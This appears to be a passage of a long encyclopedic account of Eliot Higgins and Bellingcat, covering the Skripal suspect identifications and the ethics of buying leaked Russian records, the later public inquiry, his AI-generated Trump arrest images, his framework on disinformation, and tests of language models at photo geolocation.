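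Bellingcat named the first man on 26 September, in *Skripal Suspect Boshirov Identified as GRU Colonel Anatoliy Chepiga* (2018). The team had guessed which military academy might have trained such an officer and found that one of its graduates, Chepiga, was a Hero of Russia, the country's highest award, for reasons nobody had published. It then traced him through leaked databases to a passport file with a photograph. Other journalists looked for public evidence while articles mentioning Chepiga disappeared from Russian websites. Bellingcat's *Anatoliy Chepiga Is a Hero of Russia* (2018) describes how reporters at Radio Svoboda went through hundreds of online galleries from the academy. The academy displays his name and portrait among its heroes, and the portrait looks very much like Boshirov. Outsiders can compare the two pictures themselves, so the portrait is better evidence for them than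 the passport file.

Bellingcat took longer to identify Petrov. On 8 October it named him as Alexander Mishkin, a military doctor, in *Second Skripal Poisoning Suspect Identified as Dr. Alexander Mishkin* (2018), and a day later it explained the search in *Full report* (2018). Shishmakov had changed only his surname when he went under cover, so the team supposed that Petrov might have done the same. Because Petrov's file mentioned St Petersburg, the team searched leaked databases of the city's residents for an Alexander Yevgeniyevich born on 13 July 1979. They found only one, Mishkin, who had lived across the street from the military medical academy.

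The match could have been a coincidence, because at least three real Russians called Alexander Petrov were born on that day and St Petersburg has more than five million people. The team therefore looked for a man of the same name in Moscow and found one in a car insurance database. It bought the history of his car, then a newer insurance database that a Russian website was selling. The newer database gave the owner's birth date, which matched, and his address, which was the headquarters of the GRU, so a coincidence seems very unlikely.

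To check the name, the team also wrote to hundreds of graduates of the medical academy. One, who asked to stay anonymous, had recognised Mishkin on RT and said the security services had been telling his classmates to keep quiet. The Insider sent a reporter to Mishkin's home village, Loyga, which has no road to the rest of Russia, and residents there recognised Petrov as "our local boy". Of the steps in the investigation, this visit would have been the easiest for a sceptical newspaper to repeat.

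Kyiv Post noted that Bellingcat later identified the third man, who had travelled to London under the name Sergey Fedotov. Bellingcat gave his real name, Denis Sergeev, in February 2019.

### The ethics of probiv

Readers could look up the hardware shop to check whether the Buk had passed through Torez, but they would have had to buy stolen records about Russian citizens to check whether Petrov was Mishkin. Although Bellingcat published images of many of the documents, an image of a database entry does not prove that the database is genuine.

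The trade depends on people who sell records they are supposed to protect. This is a crime in Russia, and buyers give them a reason to commit it. The sellers also take most of the risk. By the time Bellingcat was looking for a photograph of Mishkin, the FSB, Russia's domestic security service, was hunting for the sources of the leaks. Asking someone for Mishkin's passport file would have put that person in danger, so Bellingcat used a scan from an anonymous source outside the government.

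The searches also exposed people who had done nothing wrong. To place Mishkin in St Petersburg, the team looked up seven others who had shared his telephone number and more than 30 who had lived in his building. Its report on him also discussed the flat registered to his wife and daughters. According to The Irish Times' *Russian passport leak may cast light on spy methods*, Fontanka's work on the passport series produced a list of nearly 40 passport files of suspected GRU officers. Hughes thought it unsafe to assume that only intelligence or military officers received passports in blocks. If he is right, someone could be on such a list only because of their passport number.

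Bought and leaked records can be forged, since a seller might invent one for money or a government might plant one. The older databases are unlikely to contain such forgeries because they dated from 2003 and 2006, long before anyone had a motive to insert a false Mishkin. Bellingcat also checked the passport scan against three other leaked databases. Its anonymous human sources were less reliable. On 20 September it passed on a tip, which it labelled unconfirmed, from a European law-enforcement source that Petrov and Boshirov had been arrested in the Netherlands. Two weeks later the Dutch government named the Russian officers it had expelled that spring, and neither man was among them.

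Craig Murray, a former British ambassador, thought the whole story about the documents was a cover. Murray (2018), in *The Incredible Case of Boshirov and Petrov's Visas*, called Bellingcat "entirely opaque" about where they came from and pointed to the many officers and agents that MI6 and the CIA had in Russia. He had a point about the opacity, because Bellingcat wrote in its first article only that it had "reviewed" original Russian documents, and readers could not tell who had supplied them. But other media obtained Boshirov's passport file within days, so it did not take a spy agency to get one. A seller might still have been working for somebody else, which a buyer on a black market can never quite rule out.

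The case for buying the records is that nothing else would have worked. Somebody had used a chemical weapon in an English city and a woman had died. The Russian president was vouching for the suspects, and no lawful request to Moscow would have produced their files. The British government may already have had the names, but it had not told the public. DW's *Bellingcat identifies Skripal poisoning suspect* (2018) cited a Reuters report, based on sources close to the investigation, that the government knew both men's real identities. Prosecutors had already charged the two main targets with attempted murder, which makes the intrusion easier to defend than searching the records of people nobody had accused. This is a good argument for buying data in the Skripal investigation, but not for doing so whenever a story seems important.

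Grozev used the method again after the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny survived a Novichok poisoning in August 2020. He bought the phone records of a Russian scientist who had received calls before earlier poisonings, and found that FSB officers had also called him shortly before Navalny fell ill. Some officers were easy to identify because phone-book apps share the names users give their contacts, and an officer might be saved as "Igor FSB". The officers' own phone records showed where they had travelled. Bellingcat and its partners named the team in December 2020.

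Higgins later told iMEdD that Bellingcat would no longer do an investigation like the Navalny one "because it is so not open-source". He still valued the investigation for revealing what he described as a state campaign of poisoning, and he did not call it a mistake. But he objected to using its method in an organisation that asks readers to check its work.

### What the inquiry found

The inquiry report of December 2025 is the best test of Bellingcat's identifications. Hughes was sure that the three men were Mishkin, Chepiga and Sergeev, as Bellingcat had reported. He used "sure" only for facts he considered proved beyond reasonable doubt, the criminal standard.

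Much of Hughes's evidence was of a kind that Bellingcat could not buy. Petrov had told Swedish, Dutch and British visa officials that he worked for three different companies over the same years. He and Boshirov had each given the Dutch authorities a bank letter showing the same account number and the same balance, down to the kopek. In 2011 somebody using Boshirov's name had sent money to a Vladimir Chepiga, whose date of birth matched the one Boshirov later gave for his father. In Fedotov's case, Hughes relied partly on the visa form of a woman who was probably Fedotov's sister. Her parents were called Sergeev, and their first names, years of birth and birthplaces matched those Fedotov had given for his own parents.

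Hughes was more cautious than Bellingcat in places. In 2018 the team had written that there could be "little doubt" that the men got their passports through a procedure reserved for secret service officers. Hughes judged that the close passport numbers fitted this explanation but were "not conclusive". He also put no weight on people who had written online that they recognised Mishkin from the RT interview, because he could not check who they were. He heard some of the evidence in closed hearings, so the public has to trust him on part of the case, much as Bellingcat's readers had to trust Grozev.

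Hughes also concluded, DW reported, that the attack on Skripal "must have been authorized at the highest level", by Putin. Passport files and insurance records could identify the men who travelled to Salisbury, but not who had sent them. No criminal court has tried the case, and a public inquiry has no power to convict anyone. Britain charged Fedotov as well in 2021, but Temple Garden Chambers' *Dawn Sturgess Inquiry report published* (2025) notes that all three men remain in Russia, which refuses to extradite them.

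### *We Are Bellingcat*

Higgins gave his own account in *We Are Bellingcat*, which Bloomsbury published in early 2021. The book starts when he was a college dropout in a dead-end job, then covers Libya, Syria, MH17, neo-Nazis in Charlottesville and the poisonings of the Skripals and Navalny. It also describes his work as a technology adviser to the International Criminal Court and ends with a look at the future, including AI.

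Higgins argues that ordinary people who share their skills and show their working can now establish facts that governments want to hide. The British edition is subtitled *An Intelligence Agency for the People*. Higgins explained the phrase to iMEdD by saying that forty years ago the public could not imagine having access to satellite images, but now everyone does. The subtitle describes his work on Syria well. It fits the Skripal case less well, because paying insiders for secret files is what ordinary intelligence agencies do, and the public could not see how the purchases were made.

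Reviewers mostly liked the book. The Times and The Week both made it their book of the week. Jonathan Green called it "powerful" in The New York Times, and Anne Harris found it thrilling but demanding in The Irish Times. In the South China Morning Post, Peter Neville-Hadley praised its openness, which lets readers judge the evidence for themselves. Amy Zegart, a scholar of intelligence, described it in Foreign Affairs as part memoir, part manifesto and part police procedural. She also made the most useful criticism, that Higgins dwells on the benefits of citizen investigation and gives much less thought to its risks. Amateurs can name the wrong person, and a group that buys private data teaches others that this is acceptable.

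The book is a good guide to what Higgins believes and how he remembers events, but a poor source for settling his disputes with critics, because he chose which cases to include and had reason to prefer the ones that turned out well. The 2018 reports are more useful on the Skripal case because they include the failed searches and the guesses as well as the result.

### Honours and costs

Higgins's main honours span ten years:

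- In 2015 he and Bellingcat received the special prize of the Hanns Joachim Friedrichs Award, a German prize for excellence in journalism.
- In 2019 Foreign Policy put him on its list of Global Thinkers.
- In 2021 Politico Europe named him one of the 28 most influential people in Europe, in its "Disrupters" category.
- In January 2025 the University of Leicester, in the city where he had started the blog, announced an honorary degree for the journalist "who identified Salisbury poisoners".
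- In 2025 Leiden University gave him an honorary doctorate for using open sources to support historical accuracy and fair trials, including as evidence in international criminal cases.

The Leicester wording gives Higgins too much credit. He built the organisation, but by his own account Grozev had the idea and bought the records, and The Insider did much of the reporting in Russia. The reason Leiden gave describes Higgins's contribution better.

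Russia responded with hacking and legal pressure. In 2016 the security company ThreatConnect reported that hackers it linked to Russian military intelligence had sent Higgins and other Bellingcat researchers emails designed to steal their passwords. In October 2021 Russia's Justice Ministry declared Bellingcat a "foreign agent", which obliges groups to label everything they publish and report their finances. In July 2022 Russia declared it "undesirable", which makes it a crime for Russians to take part in its work. Bellingcat was based abroad and could carry on, so the legal measures mainly threatened people in Russia who might have helped it.

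Grozev faced the greatest physical danger. Russia put him on a wanted list in December 2022. In 2025 a London court jailed six Bulgarians for spying for Russia. The group had followed Grozev and Roman Dobrokhotov, the editor of The Insider, across Europe, and its leaders had discussed kidnapping or killing the two men.

In late 2021 Yevgeny Prigozhin, a Russian businessman close to Putin, sued Higgins personally, but not Bellingcat, for libel in London over tweets that linked to reports about Prigozhin's role in the Wagner mercenary group. Prigozhin was under British sanctions, but the Treasury had allowed his lawyers to take his money for the case. The lawyers withdrew after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. In May 2022, after Prigozhin failed to comply with court orders, the judge struck out the claim without ruling on whether the tweets were true. Higgins put his costs at about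 £70,000. In September 2022 Prigozhin announced that he had founded Wagner.

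## AI-generated images: the Trump arrest pictures and his views on AI since

A year before his fake pictures of Trump's arrest spread around the world, Higgins (2022) argued in *The big idea*, a Guardian column, that disinformation spreads mainly because social media bring together people, such as flat earthers and anti-vaxxers, who would otherwise struggle to find like-minded company. He thought state troll farms played a smaller part. AI was still a subject for the future, and *We Are Bellingcat* discusses it in its closing pages.

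### Fifty pictures of an arrest

In March 2023 Midjourney released Version 5 of its image generator, which makes pictures from written descriptions. On 16 March Higgins posted a thread of what he called attempts at "realistic news images". The Dispatch reported that they included a peace summit between Joe Biden and Vladimir Putin and a first version of the Donald Trump arrest pictures.

A Manhattan grand jury was then considering charges against Trump over hush money, and Trump had predicted that the police would arrest him on Tuesday 21 March. The day before, Higgins posted two pictures with the words "Making pictures of Trump getting arrested while waiting for Trump's arrest", according to The Decoder's *Fake images of Trump's arrest herald the Deepfake era*. The thread grew to 50 pictures. They show police officers pulling Trump to the ground in a New York street, his children reacting,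 and Trump going to jail. He then breaks out, as in *The Shawshank Redemption*, and eats burgers in what looks like a McDonald's. Higgins told BuzzFeed News that the pictures had "kind of formed a narrative" and that he found it amusing.

The pictures soon had more than five million views. By Wednesday Higgins had lost access to Midjourney and assumed he had been banned. The company gave him no reason and did not answer reporters, so his account is the only direct evidence of a ban, but Midjourney also blocked the word "arrested" in prompts at about the same time. The block achieved little, since The Decoder found that "Trump in handcuffs" still worked. One subscriber cancelled a $50-a-month plan in protest at losing an ordinary English word. Higgins did not resent losing access and said he had probably been pushing his luck.

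Infowars, the conspiracy site, mocked a "Bellingcat Journo" for using AI to fantasise about Trump's arrest. Shirin Anlen, a media technologist at the human rights group Witness, said in *That photo of Trump being tackled by police isn't what you think* (Lajka and Marcelo, 2023) that it was not enough for people like Higgins to state that their pictures came from AI, because others reshare them without that context. An Instagram post that presented some of his pictures as genuine got more than 79,000 likes.

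Higgins replied that he had wanted to show how well and how badly Midjourney depicted real scenes, and had not meant to deceive anyone. He had said in the thread that the pictures were AI-generated. He also thought their flaws would give them away, though he admitted to Quartz he could not say whether an average person would notice a three-legged Trump.

There is little doubt that Higgins acted in good faith, but his defence is weak given his experience. He had spent ten years dealing with footage that had lost its original caption, such as a video of a helicopter from Chechnya that was later presented as Syrian, and he knew that a picture copied from a tweet loses the label in the text. A mark across the picture would have been more likely to stay with it.

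Higgins later wrote an article, *How to protect democracies from falsehoods?*, with Natalie Martin, a politics scholar at the University of Nottingham. It distinguishes disinformation, which people spread deliberately to cause harm, from misinformation, which they spread without knowing it is false. By these definitions, his thread was neither when he posted it. The pictures became misinformation when people who believed they were real shared them, and disinformation if anyone shared them knowing they were fake and intending harm.

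### Would the pictures pass as evidence?

Higgins told Quartz at the time that there are "images as evidence and images as information", and that AI-generated ones can serve as disinformation. A court or newsroom has to authenticate a picture before relying on it as evidence of a fact, but a person scrolling past takes in what it seems to show as information. Higgins doubted that pictures like his would pass authentication, but he expected them to cause confusion where nobody checks.

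The picture of officers pulling Trump to the pavement shows why Higgins was fairly confident. An investigator could check it the same way he and his colleagues had checked the photograph of the missile launcher in Torez.

- **Place.** The building in the background looks very like Trump Tower. The doors, windows, kerb and street furniture would also have to match photographs of the real entrance. A generator has no need to get these right. A fake picture of Putin kneeling before Xi Jinping, which circulated that same week, failed this check because the room did not match the one where the two men had met.
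- **Time.** Without a real place, chronolocation from shadows has little to work with. There was also no arrest for it to show, on that day or any earlier one.
- **Source.** The Torez photograph troubled sceptics because nobody would say who had taken it. Here, a search for the earliest copy leads to Higgins's own thread, where he says he made it.
- **Other angles.** A street arrest of a former president in Manhattan would leave dozens of videos by passers-by and press photographers. The 50 pictures might look like such a collection, but they do not agree with one another. Lajka and Marcelo noted that in some of them Trump himself is wearing a police utility belt.

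None of these checks depends on spotting visual flaws such as deformed hands, from which Higgins took too much comfort. He told BuzzFeed News that he was not yet worried about people using AI to muddy his work, since Midjourney's faces "always look a bit weird". Developers could fix that, and Version 5 had already improved the hands. Comparing an image with footage from other angles will stay useful for longer, because a forger would have to invent many witnesses who agree with one another and post their footage under separate names. But this check works best in a crowded city. If somebody faked a rocket launch from an empty field, the lack of other footage would prove very little.

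The checks also take time, from some minutes for the quickest, finding the earliest copy, to what can be days for matching a street. Sharing a picture takes a second, and people do it most readily when it suits what they already want to believe. Higgins said his thread proved "how quickly images that appeal to individuals interests and biases can become viral". Corrections often don't reach the people who saw the picture. Meta told Quartz that it had labelled his pictures misleading on Facebook and Instagram, yet fakes of Trump in an orange jumpsuit were still easy to find there under a hashtag.

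Higgins suggested that social media companies build detectors for AI-generated images into their platforms. A reliable detector would check images as fast as people share them, but it would not catch a genuine video with a false caption, which was the usual problem in Syria.

### An excuse to disbelieve

By 2024 his worry had changed. He told WIRED that June that he thought AI's main effect was to give people "permission to not believe stuff that is true", although people expect it to make others believe false things. In a fuller version of the remark, in Nieman Lab's *How to lead an army of digital sleuths in the age of AI*, he explains that because AI can now generate anything, even an entire war zone, anyone can dismiss a real picture as a fake.

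This threatens Bellingcat's work more than the Trump pictures did. A fake that fails verification does little damage to images as evidence. But if people can dismiss any picture as AI-generated, verifying a real one helps an investigator less.

Governments were making such denials long before image generators, but the Russian Defence Ministry backed its denial of the Luhansk video with a claim about a billboard, which Bellingcat could check. A person who says "that's AI" makes no claim about anything in the frame, so an investigator has less to refute. The best answer is to show that the scene matches a real place and that unconnected people filmed the same event. That should persuade someone who is honestly unsure, but it won't persuade someone who wants the kind of excuse Higgins was talking about.

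How often people dismiss real footage as fake is hard to measure, and false denials still succeed without that claim. At a Royal Society of Arts event in London in February 2026, Higgins described Bellingcat's work on the shooting of Alex Pretti in the United States. He said videos showed somebody removing Pretti's gun before the shots, yet within hours the Department of Homeland Security was claiming that Pretti had waved it threateningly. In his account, reported in The Ecologist's *Speaking truth to power*, officials had no need to call the footage fake and simply put out a different story.

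### Verification, deliberation and accountability

Cases like this led Higgins to a more general theory, which he set out at the Cambridge Disinformation Summit in 2025 and then, with Martin, in *Verification, deliberation, accountability*, a report for the British think tank Demos that October. Under this theory, the VDA framework, a democracy must be able to establish what is true, debate it so that people can see their voices matter, and hold power to account. Each ability depends on the one before, because people need to agree on what happened before they can debate it, and need to debate it before they can settle who should answer for it.

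In the last century, Higgins told The Atlantic's podcast in Galaxy Brain's *America's Slide Toward Simulated Democracy with Eliot Higgins* (2025), institutions did most of this work. Newspapers verified, parliaments deliberated and courts held people to account. He and Martin distinguish three conditions that these functions can be in:

- **Substantial.** The function works, and the public can see that it does. Higgins regards this as an ideal that no democracy fully reaches.
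- **Hollow, or performative.** The forms survive but little comes of them. His British example is the Leveson inquiry into the press, which in his words ended with "a couple of people writing a report and not much happening". He also puts online videos in which one person debates twenty opponents in this group, because the participants are there to produce clips and nobody expects to change their mind.
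- **Simulated.** People in power use the forms for the opposite purpose. Propaganda takes the place of verification, manufactured outrage takes the place of debate, and scapegoating takes the place of accountability. Elections may continue, but the system is so skewed that they hardly count. Higgins named Hungary and Turkey in late 2025 and thought the United States was well on the way.

Simulation is typical of what Higgins calls disordered discourse. Byline Times' *Outside the system* (2025) defines this as belief systems that "reinforce themselves, reject correction" and cut people off from any shared standard. People inside such a system still check claims and argue about them, but they trust only sources that agree with them. Higgins wrote in a March 2025 thread, reproduced in Daughter Number Three's *Disordered Discourse* (2025), that disordered discourse had captured first the Republican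 Party and then the American state.

He blames social media feeds for much of this. He argues that attention has replaced information as the scarce resource, so platforms promote whatever holds attention, which is usually anger. He told iMEdD that anyone who shares a post now distributes information as a newspaper does, but without checking it. People also drift towards groups that admire them for their most extreme opinions, and leaving such a group can mean losing their only friends. He compared the result to cults that need no leader because an algorithm brings in members. He also points to a loss of trust, which he thinks is partly deserved because many people work hard and do worse than their parents did.

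AI plays a small part in this account. Higgins and Martin write that smartphones sped up an old problem, that AI has already helped bad actors produce more content faster, and that it may make things even worse. In the framework, AI mainly damages verification, by adding fakes and giving people an excuse to reject real footage, while the feeds and the distrust would exist without it.

Higgins's quoted remarks from the February 2026 event do not mention AI, and the warning about deepfakes in The Ecologist comes from the article's author. The word "slopaganda" in the title of One Decision's June 2026 podcast, *Bellingcat Founder Eliot Higgins on the War for Truth*, is also the programme's wording, not his. He does not discuss AI alignment (the problem of making AI systems pursue the aims people intend) or catastrophic risk from AI in his comments to BuzzFeed News, Quartz and iMEdD or in his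 article with Martin. His views on either cannot be inferred from his concern about fake images.

### Objections to the framework

The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank in Washington, published a paper in 2025 arguing that the worry about misinformation is overblown and politicised, and harms free speech. Byline Times called the paper misleading but accepted one of its main complaints, that people do not agree on what misinformation means.

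The VDA framework has a similar difficulty. Higgins calls the Leveson inquiry hollow because of its outcome, but someone who liked the outcome could call it substantial. Without a test that both would accept in advance, "simulated" may come to describe any institution that reached an answer the speaker thinks is wrong. People in disordered communities already talk about courts and newspapers this way.

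Higgins's theory also doesn't fully fit the history, because by his own account verification and accountability had failed badly before Facebook or Twitter existed. He told Galaxy Brain that he gave up on politics for several years after the 2003 invasion of Iraq, because governments had told clear lies and gone to war despite huge protests. He accepts that the old institutions were imperfect and sees social media feeds and institutional failure as parts of one problem. That is reasonable, but it makes it hard to say how much would improve if the platforms changed their algorithms.

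His main remedy is education, which he already preferred to regulation in a 2023 Financial Times article. He and Martin want British schools, colleges and universities to teach open-source investigation, with younger pupils starting on simple local questions. They doubt that fact-checks by the mainstream media reach people who get their news online, many of whom distrust the media anyway. But as with the Trump pictures, checking a picture takes longer than sharing it, and even trained pupils won't geolocate every picture in their feeds. The proposal makes more sense as a way of teaching people when not to share, and Higgins and Martin say they want readers who are sceptical without being cynical. A school trial could measure whether lessons make people more careful about what they share.

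### Language models that find places

AI can also speed up the checking. In April 2025 Higgins wrote that language models had become dramatically better at geolocation and chronolocation since Bellingcat tested them in 2023. He was not worried about his job. Willison (2025) quotes him comparing the change to "the difference between a hand whisk and an electric whisk", where the cook still has to check the result.

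Bellingcat's researchers, not Higgins, ran the tests. In June 2025 they gave 20 models 25 travel photographs each and used Google Lens, an ordinary reverse image search, as the control. The Map Room's *AI Chatbots and Geolocation* (2025) reports that a few ChatGPT models did slightly better than Lens and the rest did worse. Google's AI Mode came first in a second round that August.

The third round, in October 2026, was much harder. Anthropic had written in September that its models were approaching "superhuman capabilities for geolocating outdoor photos", based on a comparison with players of GeoGuessr, a game in which people guess where Google Street View images come from. In *Can LLMs Supercharge Geolocations?*, Postma and Ramalho (2026) used 52 photographs that had never appeared online, so no model could find or remember a published copy. Each model had to give a single set of coordinates.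 The test included versions of Claude, Gemini, ChatGPT, Grok, Mistral and Kimi, and two specialised geolocation tools.

They scored the answers in two ways. The game's own formula gives far more points for a guess 200 km out than for one 2,000 km out, but nearly the same points for errors of 5 km and 500 metres. They therefore added a logarithmic score from 0 to 100, on which every tenfold improvement counts the same, whether from 500 km to 50 km or from 5 km to 500 metres.

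Anthropic's Opus and Fable models and Google's Gemini 4 Argon did best. The top models placed more than half of the 52 photographs within 25 km, and several placed at least 10 within 1 km. Postma and Ramalho found that the best models could narrow down a location faster than a person under some conditions, but none came close to reliably finding the exact spot.

Accuracy of 25 km is extremely useful for a first search, because it narrows a whole country to a district that an investigator can search on satellite images. It is far too coarse to support a finding, however. The argument over the Ghouta rockets, for example, depended on whether the launch site was two kilometres away or six.

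Verifying a photograph also involves checking when it was taken and by whom. In a separate test, Columbia Journalism Review's *Why AI models are bad at verifying photos* found that models were better at identifying a photograph's location than its date, and worst at identifying the photographer. Getting the location wrong often led to errors about the date and photographer.

Requiring a model to return coordinates also assumes that somebody took the picture somewhere. Given a picture of the fake arrest, the model might well return the coordinates of Trump Tower, correctly identifying the building that the picture resembles. An investigator would still have to compare the doors and windows with the real ones to learn that the street in the picture does not exist.
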